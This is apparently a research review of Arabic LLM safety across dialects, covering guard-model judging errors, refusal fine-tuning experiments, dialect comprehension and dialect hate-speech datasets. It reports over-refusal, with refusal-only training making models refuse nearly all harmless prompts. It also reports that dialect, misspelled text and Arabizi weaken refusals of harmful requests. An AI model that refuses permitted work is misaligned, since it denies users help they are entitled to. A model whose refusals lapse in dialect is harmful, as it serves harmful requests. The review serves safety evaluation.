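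The answers are in MSA whether the question was in MSA or Lebanese, so weak comprehension of Lebanese should hardly affect a guard that reads only the answer. This removes the main reason to expect more judging errors on dialect questions, except with a guard such as FanarGuard, which also reads the question.

But answers in the same variety can still differ in content. A model that only partly understands a Moroccan question may give a vague or muddled answer, which may be harder to label than a clear refusal or set of instructions. ALLaM's results need particular care because it produced 13 of the 15 Moroccan answers, and Moroccan is the only dialect in which its average rate of harmful answers rose. Its answers on intellectual property are enough to explain that rise, but they are also the most likely to include dialect that the guard had to label.

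The habit also means that hardly anyone has tested these guards on answers in dialect. As models learn to reply in the user's dialect, today's accuracy figures will apply less and less to the answers users receive.

### How judging errors change a gap

Two numbers describe a judge's errors: the share of unsafe answers that it catches, *c*, and the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags, *f*. If *t* is the true unsafe-response rate, the measured rate is

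measured rate = *c* × *t* + *f* × (1 − *t*)

All values in this example are assumed. The true rate of unsafe answers in MSA is 20%, and the judge catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. The measured MSA rate is therefore 0.90 × 20 + 0.05 × 80 = 22.0%. The table shows how the measured rate in a dialect changes with the true rate and the judge's errors.

| True rate in dialect | *c* in dialect | *f* in dialect | Measured rate in dialect | True gap | Measured gap |
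|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 90% | 5% | 27.1% | +6.0 | +5.1 |
| 26% | 90% | 10% | 30.8% | +6.0 | +8.8 |
| 26% | 70% | 5% | 21.9% | +6.0 | −0.1 |
| 26% | 60% | 5% | 19.3% | +6.0 | −2.7 |
| 20% | 90% | 10% | 26.0% | 0.0 | +4.0 |

In the first row, the judge makes the same errors in both varieties, which only shrinks the gap. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by *c* − *f*, here 0.85. The gap shrinks much more when the judge catches few unsafe answers. At the rates Llama Guard 4 showed in the human audit, a true gap of 6 points would appear as only about 1.2 points.

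The other rows are more worrying. Extra false alarms in dialect widen the measured gap, and in the last row they produce a gap where none exists. Extra misses in dialect hide the gap or even reverse it.

When the error rates are known, it is possible to undo the damage. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests:

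estimated true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

For the first row this gives (27.1 − 5) / 0.85 = 26%, the true rate. But *c* and *f* must be estimated from human labels, and those estimates have errors too. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a margin of error of about five points either way requires about 200 labelled answers, even with unlimited test data. That margin is too wide to measure most of the dialect shifts in SalamahBench.

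Measuring the judge's error rates once, in MSA, and using them for every dialect saves labels but can make the measured gap less accurate. In the fourth row, this would turn a measured gap of −2.7 into −3.2, even further from the true +6. Fiedler (2026) shows the same failure with real data in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Fiedler compared two models on biology questions and applied a single set of error rates to both, although the judge was much better at grading one model than the other. The corrected result favored the wrong model with high confidence. Fiedler advises checking the judge separately on each group before sharing a correction, and the same reasoning applies to two varieties of Arabic.

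Without error rates for each variety, nobody can properly correct SalamahBench's gaps, but the formula shows how much the judge's error rates would have to differ between varieties to create them. For Karnak's 5.1-point rise in Lebanese to be false, Qwen3Guard would have to wrongly flag safe answers at a rate about 6.5 points higher for Lebanese prompts than for MSA prompts, or catch unsafe answers at a rate about 24 points higher. Either difference is hard to believe because nearly all the answers are in MSA. Qwen 3.8's increase on intellectual property would require a difference of at least 15 points in the false-alarm rate.

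However, a difference of less than two points in the false-alarm rate would be enough to produce Fanar's average rise of 1.5 points, and no published audit is large enough to rule out such a difference.

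## Does safety training in Modern Standard Arabic carry over to dialects?

Much of the effect of safety training in MSA probably carries over to dialects, but the evidence is incomplete. In the most direct experiment, Zbib and colleagues trained five models on refusals in MSA, then tested them on AraSafe, which is mostly MSA, and on Arabizi. All five refused harmful requests more often in both, but the improvement in Arabizi was much smaller. The team did not train any model on dialect or report how the trained models respond to Egyptian or Levantine.

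### Why refusals alone are not enough

The team used translation models to translate harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a public English safety dataset, into MSA, and paired each one with a refusal. They mixed these with ordinary requests and helpful answers from a separate Arabic collection. They then trained the same five versions of ALLaM, Fanar, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 that they had tested as released. These models could already refuse harmful prompts, so the new training could only strengthen or weaken that ability.

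In each training step, a model processes 32 examples, and its parameters shift slightly to make the target answers more likely. If r is the share of refusals among the examples, training reduces a total that is roughly

loss = (1 − r) × L(helpful answers) + r × L(refusals)

where L is the average of −log p, and p is the probability that the model gives to the target answer. When every example is a refusal, r is 1 and the first term vanishes. The easiest way to reduce the loss is then to make a refusal more likely after any prompt, because no example penalises the model for refusing to give a recipe.

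Zbib and colleagues trained models only on refusals to show how quickly they come to refuse benign prompts. ALLaM's refusal rate on benign AraSafe prompts rose from 19% to 30% after five steps, or 160 examples. After ten steps, the rate was 99.9% for ALLaM, 100% for Llama and 96% for Fanar. The Qwen models changed more slowly but passed 80% by step 30, after 960 examples. The sudden jump is partly due to the training set-up, in which the size of each adjustment grows over the first five steps.

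Adding helpful examples to the training mix restores the missing penalty. The table gives B / H on AraSafe, in per cent, for different shares of refusals in the mix. The last row shows refusal-only training after 30 steps.

| Refusals in mix | ALLaM | Fanar | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new training | 19.4 / 86.2 | 28.8 / 74.7 | 10.6 / 79.6 | 9.5 / 71.1 | 8.3 / 69.9 |
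| 5% | 17.7 / 92.4 | 8.6 / 79.0 | 26.1 / 93.5 | 22.6 / 92.0 | 18.8 / 92.0 |
| 20% | 25.8 / 94.7 | 13.3 / 86.8 | 34.9 / 96.2 | 32.4 / 95.8 | 27.8 / 95.8 |
| 30% | 28.1 / 94.7 | not tested | 35.9 / 95.5 | 35.3 / 96.3 | 30.6 / 96.0 |
| 100% | 99.9 / 100 | 96.8 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 82.8 / 100 | 85.4 / 99.8 |

A training mix with only 5% refusals raised H above 90% for every model except Fanar. For those four models, increasing the share of refusals to 30% added two to four points to H but 10 to 13 points to B, which is a poor tradeoff for most uses. The runs also differed in the amount of training, so the table does not isolate the effect of the refusal ratio.

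Mixing made ALLaM more selective. Refusal-only training brought its H to 92.3% at a B of 30.0%, while the best mixed run had the same H at a B of 16.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, mixing seems mostly to have stopped B from rising further, without making the model much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Refusal-only training had taken that model to a B of 18.4% and an H of 92.0% by step 10, almost exactly where the 5% mix left it.

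### The best runs, DPO and guards

For each model, the team picked the mixed run with the lowest B among those with an H of about 90% or more. They then tried adding DPO, using 20,000 pairs of answers that favoured refusals for harmful prompts and helpful answers for harmless ones. They also tried adding Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta that does not officially support Arabic. The table again gives B / H on AraSafe.

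| Model | As released | After SFT | SFT, then DPO | SFT plus guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 19.4 / 86.2 | 16.5 / 92.3 | 16.3 / 88.1 | 16.9 / 89.2 |
| Fanar | 28.8 / 74.7 | 14.0 / 90.0 | not measured | 22.0 / 93.7 |
| Llama 3 | 10.6 / 79.6 | 22.0 / 92.8 | 31.3 / 96.2 | 18.5 / 89.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5 / 71.1 | 22.6 / 92.8 | 17.9 / 86.1 | 14.8 / 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3 / 69.9 | 18.6 / 92.4 | 13.7 / 89.5 | 11.6 / 86.9 |

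SFT improved both rates for ALLaM and Fanar. For the other three models, H also rose, but B at least doubled. Qwen2.5-7B refused about 280 more of the 1,254 harmful prompts, but also about 1,120 more of the 10,823 harmless ones. Since the team chose each run by its AraSafe scores and then reported those scores, the results probably overstate performance slightly. Repeating the runs with two other random seeds gave similar figures, although Fanar's average H fell just short of 90%.

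DPO made three models more permissive and Llama stricter, so it is not a general improvement. The guard unexpectedly lowered H for four of the five trained models, which a filter that only blocks answers could not do. Either the guard could override a refusal, or the judge did not classify blocked answers as blocked, but the paper does not explain which.

### A smaller gain in Arabizi

The team gave the chosen SFT models the 210 harmful and 520 harmless Arabizi prompts from the refusal test. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals for H.

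| Model | H before | H after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 70.0% (63.5–75.8) | 74.8% (68.5–80.2) | 45.0% | 43.3% |
| Fanar | 43.8% (37.3–50.6) | 53.3% (46.6–60.0) | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3 | 83.8% (78.2–88.2) | 88.6% (83.6–92.2) | 49.6% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.9% (17.7–29.0) | 34.8% (28.6–41.4) | 14.6% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.0% (24.2–36.5) | 43.3% (36.8–50.1) | 8.3% | 11.2% |

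H rose for every model, but none reached 90%, and three remain near or below 50%. If the before and after answers are treated as separate samples, only the two Qwen increases are clearly larger than chance would explain, and Fanar's is borderline. A paired comparison might confirm the others, but it cannot be done from the published totals.

The shortfall also appears in the number of missed refusals, harmful prompts that a model did not refuse. Training removed 75% of Qwen2.5-7B's missed refusals on AraSafe but only 19% in Arabizi. For the other four models, it removed 44% to 75% on AraSafe and 15% to 29% in Arabizi. The two sets contain different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is large for every model.

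Llama's apparent gain is also doubtful. Its H rose by 4.8 points, but its B rose by 7.5, so it mainly became more likely to refuse any prompt in Arabizi.

Zbib and colleagues suggest that training only on MSA refusals may have limited the transfer. They rightly call this a hypothesis, because they had no model trained on Arabizi refusals for comparison.

### The missing dialect test

Zbib and colleagues list the trained models' results for Egyptian and Levantine among the details missing from their records. The best substitute is the behaviour of the models as released, since their developers had already trained them to refuse. In Egyptian, Qwen2.5-7B refused 83% as many harmful prompts as in MSA, Fanar 94% as many, and ALLaM slightly more. Most of that earlier training's effect on harmful prompts therefore carried over to the dialect, whatever languages the training used.

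Qwen2.5-7B refused only 34% as many prompts in Arabizi as in MSA. Egyptian in Arabic script is evidently a milder change from MSA, so new MSA training would probably transfer better to Egyptian than to Arabizi, though this is a guess and applies only to H. ALLaM already refused 31% of the harmless Egyptian prompts, and it would be useful to know whether MSA training lowered or raised that rate.

A direct test would train one copy of a model on MSA refusals and another on the same refusals in dialect, with equal numbers of examples, and then measure each copy's refusal rate in both varieties. If the numbers differed, an improvement might come from the extra data rather than the dialect. Zbib and colleagues say that such comparisons are still needed, and there may be no published ones yet.

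If dialect appears only in the harmful training examples, a model may learn to refuse everything in dialect, since that would reduce its loss, much as the five models trained only on refusals learned to refuse everything. The training data would also need harmless dialect requests with helpful answers. Zaghouani and colleagues' human-written prompts could supply many of the requests, but someone would still have to write the answers, and any prompts used for training could no longer serve as a fair test.

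### What developers train on

The available accounts of Arabic safety data contain little information about dialect refusals. *Jais 2* describes two datasets. To build one of them, the team started with 30 public datasets of offensive and inoffensive Arabic, covering several dialects, and cleaned them down to 205,125 texts. A language model then explained in MSA why each text was or was not offensive. The team dropped cases where the model disagreed with the existing label, leaving 136,393 examples.

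This data includes examples of abuse in dialect, but it trains Jais 2 to explain offensive language rather than to refuse harmful requests. A harmful request may contain no offensive language, such as a polite request in Moroccan Arabic for help with fraud. The other set, the 116,000 generated questions and answers, deals with requests directly by pairing deliberately provocative questions with safe answers across 30 types of risk, but its description does not specify a variety of Arabic.

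*Fanar 2.0* reports about 4 million supervised fine-tuning examples and 280,000 preference pairs, covering general abilities as well as safety. The developers filtered public datasets, translated the ones they kept into Arabic, and generated more examples with other models. They also collected data on weak points, including dialect understanding and attempts to bypass safety rules. Some preference pairs came from answers that users had disliked. Users presumably sometimes write in dialect, so these pairs may include dialect, but *Fanar 2.0* does not report how many do.

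It doesn't give a dialect share for FanarGuard's training data either. But dialect coverage is needed. One of the unsafe exchanges it prints from Fanar's user logs begins with a Gulf Arabic request about fake antivirus software, which the model answers in MSA.

Karnak's training history may affect its safety more than its Arabic data does. *Fanar 2.0* reports that Karnak's developers fine-tuned it from a Qwen3 model that could already follow instructions. Karnak probably inherited some of that model's refusals, though the later training may have weakened them. Zbib and colleagues cite earlier research in which fine-tuning made a model less safe even when the new data was harmless. ALLaM's developers, by contrast, trained their 7-billion-parameter model from scratch.

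### How well do models handle dialect?

Models understand dialect somewhat less well than MSA. Altakrori and colleagues gave their exam questions to 19 open models with between 1 and 13 billion parameters. The models answered 51.9% correctly in MSA and 47.7% on average across the five dialects, where guessing would score 25%. They scored 49.8% in Emirati, 48.9% in Egyptian, 48.2% in Saudi, 46.6% in Syrian and 45.0% in Moroccan. They scored 62.8% in English, so the drop from English to MSA was more than twice the drop from MSA to dialect.

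Larger models did better on the dialect questions in the tests for *Jais 2*. Qwen2.5-72B scored 71.6% and the 70-billion-parameter Jais 2 scored 67.3%, compared with 50.6% for Qwen2.5-7B.

A model can understand a dialect without recognising it. Altakrori and colleagues asked the 19 models to choose the variety of each question from six options, and the models identified dialects correctly only 18% of the time, barely better than guessing. Telling the models which dialect they were reading lowered their exam scores by about two points. A safety instruction that only names the user's dialect may therefore not help much.

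Producing dialect is a much bigger problem. Robinson and colleagues tested nine models on eight dialects and scored each response by multiplying an estimate of how dialectal it was by an estimate of how likely it was to come from the right country. Almost all the average scores were below 50% when the prompt was in dialect. When an English prompt asked for a particular dialect, only GPT-4o scored above 13%, and only for half of the dialects. One of the researchers needed 14 turns of conversation to get ChatGPT to reply in Egyptian Arabic.

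Later training seems to have favoured MSA, and poor language skills were not the main reason the models failed to reply in dialect. Native speakers of Egyptian and Syrian Arabic judged that GPT-4o and Cohere's Command-R+ wrote fluently and did what users asked, but usually in the wrong variety. Versions of Cohere's models without the later stages of training were better at staying in the user's dialect, though worse at following instructions. Command-R+ also used more dialect when the prompt included five worked examples, which shows that it already had the ability.

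Since models understand dialects less well than MSA, a developer might translate each request into MSA before passing it to the chat model. Altakrori and colleagues tested a similar approach on exam questions, though they did not measure refusals. Translating the questions into English raised the average score by 5.6 points, but two models that were weak in Arabic accounted for much of this, and ALLaM and Fanar gained less than two points each. Translating the English versions into MSA reduced the average gain to 0.3 points.

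### Is weaker comprehension the cause?

The evidence does not fit well with the idea that poor understanding of dialect causes the safety gap. If poor understanding were the cause, the models that understand dialect worst should have the largest gaps, and when they fail to refuse a harmful request, many of their answers should be too confused to help anyone.

ALLaM and the first Fanar lose similar amounts of accuracy in dialect. On the exam questions, ALLaM scores 3.7 points lower in Egyptian than in MSA and 5.0 points lower in Syrian, while Fanar scores 2.8 and 6.7 points lower. But they fail in different ways in Egyptian. ALLaM refuses more of the harmless prompts, while Fanar refuses fewer of the harmful ones.

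The results from Abdelnasser and colleagues suggest the same. The next table compares each model's average Dialect Shift with its three dialect scores from *Fanar 2.0*. Belebele is a reading test, and the other two scores come from exam questions in Egyptian and Levantine. The two sources may have tested different releases of ALLaM.

| Model | Belebele | Egyptian exams | Levantine exams | Mean Dialect Shift |
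|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnak | 85.3% | 72.4% | 75.2% | +3.9 |
| Fanar 27B | 86.8% | 66.0% | 68.1% | +1.5 |
| ALLaM | 77.2% | 64.3% | 66.5% | −0.8 |

Karnak has the best exam scores and the largest increase in unsafe answers, while ALLaM has the lowest scores and no increase. Three models are far too few to show that understanding dialect makes a model less safe. But misunderstanding the questions probably doesn't explain Karnak's unsafe answers, given its scores, and a model has to understand a request reasonably well to give a useful harmful answer.

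Comprehension may still play a part. A model could understand enough of a Moroccan request to answer it but miss the word that makes it dangerous. Exam scores were lowest in Moroccan, and Karnak, Fanar and Qwen 3.8 also had their largest increases in unsafe answers in Moroccan when every prompt counted equally. But Egyptian and Levantine don't fit this pattern. Models understood Egyptian better than Syrian, yet the models in the refusal test generally behaved worse in Egyptian than in Levantine.

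### Formal wording and broken-up words

If models link refusal to the formal vocabulary of their safety data, H should fall in dialect while B stays level or falls too. Fanar and Qwen2.5-7B roughly fit this pattern in Egyptian. Robinson and colleagues found that later training pushes models towards MSA, which also makes such a link plausible, although their evidence concerns how models write, not what they refuse.

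ALLaM and Llama do not fit this pattern, because both refused many more harmless prompts in Egyptian Arabic. A link with formal vocabulary also does not explain why noisy text had about as much effect as Egyptian.

Spelling better explains the effects of the noisy prompts. The program that splits text into tokens for a model may break a misspelled word, a phonetic dialect spelling or an Arabizi form such as *9dim* into several rare tokens. If rare tokens weaken refusals, noisy MSA should have effects similar to those of dialect, and Arabizi should have the largest effects. Zbib and colleagues found broadly this pattern, but they did not count the tokens in each version of a prompt, so the link between rare tokens and weaker refusals is still unproven.

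In dialect, Qwen 3.8 gave far more unsafe answers about intellectual property but hardly any more about privacy. Dialect spellings appear in both kinds of request, so spelling alone cannot explain the difference. This suggests that the model's safety training on copyright covered fewer ways of asking, or that its refusals on that subject were already fragile.

No single explanation fits every model, but one possibility covers most of the refusal results. Unfamiliar text may weaken whatever distinction a model has learned and push it back towards its default, which differs between models. Qwen2.5 and Fanar would default to answering. ALLaM and Llama would lean towards refusing, which would explain why their B rises in Egyptian, noisy Arabic and Arabizi. Adding more refusals in dialect might then help Qwen but make ALLaM even harder to use.

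The models' internal activity could help to separate these explanations. Zbib and colleagues built a simple rule that refuses a prompt whenever the internal signal separating harmful from harmless prompts passes a threshold. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rule would have refused 83% of AraSafe's harmful prompts and 6% of its harmless ones, compared with the model's own refusal rates of 70% and 8%. Even in MSA, then, the model failed to refuse some prompts that its internal signal marked as harmful. If the signal is just as strong for Egyptian prompts, the model detects the harm but fails to refuse, and training on refusals in dialect should help. If the signal is weaker, the model is failing to detect the harm, and it may need more dialect text of every kind.

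## What dialect data on offensive language and hate speech exists?

Most dialectal Arabic text labelled for harm comes from social media posts, not requests to a chatbot. Researchers have collected insults, threats and hate speech in Levantine, Tunisian, Moroccan, Algerian, Egyptian and Gulf Arabic, mainly to train programs that detect abuse. These collections can help developers filter abusive text in dialect but are much less useful for teaching a model which requests to refuse.

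### The main collections

Levantine Arabic has relatively good data coverage. *L-HSAB* (Mulki, Haddad and colleagues, 2019) contains 5,846 Syrian and Lebanese tweets labelled normal, abusive or hateful. *Let-Mi* (Mulki and Ghanem, 2021) contains 6,550 replies sent to seven women journalists during the Lebanese protests of October 2019. Its misogynistic replies fall into seven categories, including threats, sexual harassment and "damning", which means praying for God to harm the woman. A Jordanian collection, JHSC, followed in 2024.

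Tunisian has two datasets. *T-Hsab* introduced 6,039 comments with the same three labels as L-HSAB, and *TEET! Tunisian Dataset for Toxic Speech Detection* introduced about 10,000 comments. Moroccan has MAOffens and OMCD, which contains YouTube comments. Algerian has DziriOFN, which contains Facebook comments.

*Exploratory Arabic Offensive Language Dataset Analysis* (Husain and Uzuner, 2021) surveys nine freely available datasets. The only one devoted to Egyptian Arabic has just 1,100 tweets. The team that built it also labelled 31,692 comments that the news channel Al Jazeera had deleted from its website.

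The Gulf has two sets of tweets from 2020, one Saudi and one from several countries. Secondary accounts of their sizes are unreliable. *An Annotated Corpus of Arabic Tweets for Hate Speech Analysis* (Zaghouani and Biswas, 2025) gives 3,075 tweets as the size of one set in its text and of the other in a table.

Other collections mix dialects. One has 15,050 comments from nine YouTube videos. Its three annotators were Egyptian, Iraqi and Libyan, and Mulki and colleagues mistakenly describe the comments that way. *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets* (Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater, 2024) quotes one comment that looks Moroccan. Another set covers religious hate. The remaining three are a general collection of 10,000 tweets from *Arabic Offensive Language on Twitter* (Mubarak, Rashed and colleagues, 2020), a second set of 10,000 by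 Zaghouani and Biswas, and MPOLD, which has 4,000 comments on news posts from Twitter, Facebook and YouTube (Chowdhury and colleagues, 2020).

| Dataset | Variety | Posts | Labelled harmful | Annotators | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-HSAB | Syrian, Lebanese | 5,846 | 30% abusive, 8% hateful | 3 Levantine speakers | alpha 0.77 |
| Let-Mi | Levantine | 6,550 | 48% misogynistic | 3 Levantine speakers | alpha 0.83 |
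| T-HSAB | Tunisian | 6,039 | 19% abusive, 18% hateful | 3 Tunisians | alpha 0.75 |
| Egyptian tweets | Egyptian | 1,100 | 40% offensive, 18% obscene | 3 Egyptians | 85%, obscene posts only |
| Al Jazeera comments | Mostly MSA | 31,692 | 80% offensive, 2% obscene | 3 Egyptians | 87%, obscene posts only |
| YouTube comments | Mixed | 15,050 | 39% offensive | An Iraqi, an Egyptian and a Libyan | kappa 0.70, two annotators |
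| Religious hate tweets | Mixed | 6,137 | 45% hateful | 234 people | 81% |
| Mubarak and colleagues | Mixed | 10,000 | 19% offensive | 1, with 3 checkers | kappa 0.92, on 100 tweets |
| MPOLD | Mixed | 4,000 | 17% offensive | 3 per post | – |
| Zaghouani and Biswas | Mixed | 10,000 | 60% offensive | 1 to 5 per post | kappa 0.81, on 500 tweets |

Kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for chance agreement, but the percentages in the last column do not. Unlike kappa, alpha can cover more than two annotators at once. All ten datasets are available to researchers, and Zaghouani and Biswas permit free reuse with credit.

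The agreement figures should be treated with some caution. Zaghouani and Biswas report agreement of 0.86 in their summary but 0.81 in the body of the paper. Their summary also gives 0.71 for agreement on which group a post targets, though they explain in the body that they did not measure this. Husain and Uzuner found the same prayer for the dead 26 times in the religious set, labelled hateful five times and harmless 21 times.

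### Labelling Levantine tweets

To build L-HSAB, Mulki and colleagues searched Twitter for the names of groups often targeted with abuse, such as refugees, women and Druze. They also collected tweets and replies from the timelines of politicians, activists and television presenters. This produced 57,058 tweets from March 2018 to February 2019. The team removed tweets in non-Levantine dialects by hand and filtered out duplicates, advertising and anything not in Arabic script, which left 6,000 tweets. They then removed emojis and digits from the remaining text.

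Under the guidelines, a tweet is abusive if it contains offensive, aggressive, insulting or profane language. It is hateful if it also aims that language at a person or group and demeans them for their identity, such as race, religion, gender or disability. The team's own examples do not always fit these definitions. One example of a hateful tweet is a demeaning remark about the birth of daughters that contains no swear word or direct insult.

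Many Lebanese parties are identified with a religious community, which complicated the labeling. The annotators received a list of insulting nicknames for parties and the community each party represents, so mocking the Future Movement could count as hatred of Sunnis. That reading is defensible in Lebanon, but a detector trained on such labels may mistake ordinary political abuse for religious hatred.

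Three highly educated native speakers, one man and two women, each labelled every tweet. All three chose the same label for 4,222 tweets, and two of the three agreed on another 1,624, which took the majority label. The team dropped the remaining 154, on which all three differed. Dropping them makes the dataset cleaner, but a detector in real use will still have to classify tweets that are just as ambiguous.

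The annotators mostly agreed on which tweets were normal or abusive but disagreed more about which were hateful. Mulki and colleagues found that background knowledge and personal assumptions affected the hate labels. They call the dataset reliable, but its alpha is between 0.67 and 0.80, a range that supports only tentative conclusions on the scale they cite. The dataset has only 468 hateful tweets, so a few dozen doubtful labels could matter.

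*Navigating Dialectal Bias and Ethical Complexities in Levantine Arabic Hate Speech Detection* (2024) argues that L-HSAB leans towards Lebanese politics and could cause detectors to miss Syrian, Jordanian and Palestinian abuse. The criticism is fair for Jordanian and Palestinian, which L-HSAB doesn't claim to cover. It is less convincing for Syrian, since "Syrian" is one of the most common words in the hateful tweets. The paper also gives the 2019 protests as an example of Lebanese bias, but they began months after L-HSAB's collection ended and are the subject of a different dataset, Let-Mi.

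### How collection shapes the data

Mubarak and colleagues found that only 1% to 2% of tweets in random Arabic samples were offensive. In the table's datasets, the share ranges from 17% to over 80% because most of their creators searched for abuse. Every search method finds some kinds of abuse more readily than others.

Keyword searches find abuse about the topics searched for. The T-HSAB team searched for terms such as "Jews", "Africans" and "gender equality in inheritance", and 18% of the comments they kept were hateful, compared with 8% in L-HSAB. This difference doesn't show that Tunisians post more hate than Syrians or Lebanese.

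Collecting replies to particular people has a similar effect. One journalist received 71% of the replies that Mulki and Ghanem gave their annotators, and her name is the most frequent word in the threats. A detector could learn to treat her name as a warning sign. The replies also include many general insults but only 17 examples of sexual harassment, far too few to train a detector for it.

Zaghouani and Biswas used an existing classifier to choose many of their tweets. They took 4,000 that it rated offensive with high confidence, 4,000 with medium confidence and 2,000 with low confidence, then added tweets chosen for sentiment, hate speech, spam and adult content, and removed duplicates. If the classifier missed abuse in a dialect such as Algerian, their dataset probably under-represents it.

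Mubarak and colleagues searched for tweets containing *ya* ("O"), a particle that speakers of every dialect use when addressing someone, as in "O my mother, O kind one". They chose this over lists of swear words because swear words vary so much between dialects. About 5% of tweets with one *ya* were offensive, compared with 19% of tweets with two. The team collected 660,000 tweets with two, identified the 10,000 most common phrases between the particles, and took one random tweet for each phrase.

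This method cleverly avoids the problem of dialect vocabulary, but it favours abuse addressed directly to someone. People writing about a minority have less reason to use *ya* twice than people writing to its members. Mubarak and colleagues accept that the pattern may not capture every style of abuse, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the dataset as unbiased by topic or dialect.

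Egyptian accounts for 36% of the dataset's offensive tweets, Gulf for 35% and MSA for 15%. Levantine and Maghrebi together make up the remaining 14%, or about 270 tweets. Of the vulgar tweets, 71% are in Egyptian and 13% in Gulf. None are in MSA, although MSA accounts for 21% of the hate speech.

The annotator identified the dialect of offensive tweets only, so these figures can't show which dialect's speakers are most abusive. If 36% of the clean tweets were also Egyptian, Egyptian tweets would be no more likely than others to be offensive. The shares may largely reflect who was on Twitter. Mulki and colleagues note that Levantine was not among the leading dialects on the platform.

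The platform also affects how much dialect a dataset contains. Keleg and colleagues used a program to score posts for dialectness. About 63% of the Al Jazeera comments scored below 0.1, which is close to pure MSA, compared with 28% of MPOLD and 10% of the YouTube comments. The Al Jazeera dataset is the largest in the table, but it contains less dialect than its size suggests.

Searching for emojis also avoids word lists, but it would favour people who use emojis in their insults. Husain and Uzuner found only three kinds of emoji in all the obscene posts among the 1,100 Egyptian tweets, so an emoji search would probably miss many such posts.

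### The annotator's own dialect

Familiar words can mislead an annotator from another country. *Towards Responsible Natural Language Annotation for the Varieties of Arabic* (Bergman and Diab, 2022) gives the example of a phrase that wishes someone good health in Levantine but means "go to hell" in Moroccan. One Moroccan slur is also the name of a kind of Yemeni singing.

Bergman and Diab, who worked at Meta, tested how much hate speech labels depend on who assigns them. They took about 3,000 Facebook posts from each of ten countries and compared labels from annotators living in Morocco with labels from experts on each country. Both groups decided whether to delete a post as hateful or leave it up.

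The Morocco-based annotators matched the experts most often on Moroccan posts, at 87%. They were more lenient with Moroccan posts than with posts from any other country except Saudi Arabia. To measure leniency, Bergman and Diab estimated how strong the signs of hate had to be before the annotators chose to delete a post. The researchers suggest that the annotators either understood Moroccan jokes and idioms better or gave fellow Moroccans the benefit of the doubt.

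Bergman and Diab favour native annotators, partly because of the 87% match. But the experts on Morocco may share the annotators' sympathies, and would then agree with them even where both groups were too lenient. The experts also agreed with one another on 92% of Moroccan posts but only 64% of Egyptian ones, so matching them was harder for Egypt whatever the annotator's dialect. The study makes a good case for using people who know the dialect, but it can't show whether their judgments reflect better understanding or loyalty.

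Keleg and colleagues looked for the same problem in 15 existing sets of labels for tasks such as sentiment, sarcasm and offensive language, all from projects that had assigned posts to annotators without regard to dialect. They grouped the posts into ten bands by dialectness and calculated how often all the annotators agreed in each band.

Three of the 15 datasets are for dialect identification, which is easier when a post is strongly dialectal. In eight of the other 12, annotator agreement fell as dialectness rose. The published coefficients imply that the odds of full agreement in those eight were at least 18% lower for a fully dialectal post than for one in pure MSA. Of the three offensive-language datasets, only the YouTube comments were among the eight. The Al Jazeera comments and MPOLD showed no clear decline, so the evidence is weaker for abuse than for the other tasks.

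One reason may be that insults are easy to spot. The YouTube comment that looks Moroccan scored 0.98 for dialectness, yet the Iraqi, Egyptian and Libyan annotators all labelled it hateful. It includes an insult in ordinary MSA, so they could have agreed without understanding the rest. But an annotator has to understand all of a post to be sure it is harmless. Keleg and colleagues found the decline in agreement most consistently among posts with negative labels, such as "not offensive" or "not sarcastic". Annotators who don't know a dialect may therefore be more likely to label a harmless post offensive than to miss an obvious insult.

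The obvious solution is to send each post to someone who speaks its dialect. Keleg and colleagues recommend starting with strongly dialectal posts, whose dialect a program can identify most easily, and letting any Arabic speaker label posts close to MSA. People are not always good at identifying dialects. In *The Effect of Arabic Dialect Familiarity on Data Annotation*, Abu Farha and Magdy (2022) asked 22 people to label sentences whose writers had already identified the dialect. The Levantine speakers recognised only 29% of the Levantine sentences as Levantine. The annotators were generally best at spotting sarcasm in Egyptian or their own dialect, although the study included only one Gulf speaker.

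L-HSAB, Let-Mi and T-HSAB all used native speakers as annotators. Mubarak and colleagues relied on one experienced annotator with a good knowledge of several dialects. Their kappa of 0.92 comes from three more people who labelled a sample of 100 tweets, and it doesn't measure how well any of them understood Maghrebi.

### AraDetox and its polite rewrites

*AraDetox* (El-Haj, 2026) pairs 10,500 abusive posts with civil versions of the same message. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each rewrote every post in MSA, Gulf, Levantine and Egyptian Arabic, which gives eight rewrites per post and 84,000 in total.

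The posts in AraDetox come from a collection that *From Languages to Geographies* (2024) assembled from ten older datasets, including L-HSAB, Let-Mi and T-HSAB. El-Haj kept the original harm labels, so AraDetox inherits ten different definitions of harm. It also inherits the older datasets' choices of topic and annotator.

Both models were instructed to keep the author's meaning, target and criticism but remove insults, slurs, threats and discriminatory language. The models sometimes refused, or described the post instead of rewriting it. El-Haj had them try again in those cases, and a native speaker checked the results.

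Three other native speakers, from Saudi Arabia, Jordan and Egypt, then rated all eight rewrites of each of 300 posts. Their agreement was good (kappa between 0.72 and 0.80). The table shows the share of rewrites in which they found each quality.

| Rewrites | Offence removed | Meaning kept | New content added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, MSA | 92.9% | 92.6% | 12.4% |
| Gemini, dialects | 91.9–92.4% | 89.4–91.7% | 13.8–17.5% |
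| GPT-5, MSA | 87.3% | 86.3% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5, dialects | 87.3–87.6% | 91.6–91.8% | 24.2–24.8% |

Most of the rewrites are adequate, though GPT-5 added new content to about a quarter of its dialect versions. The 300 posts include 30 from each older dataset, regardless of its size, so the rates for all 84,000 rewrites could differ somewhat.

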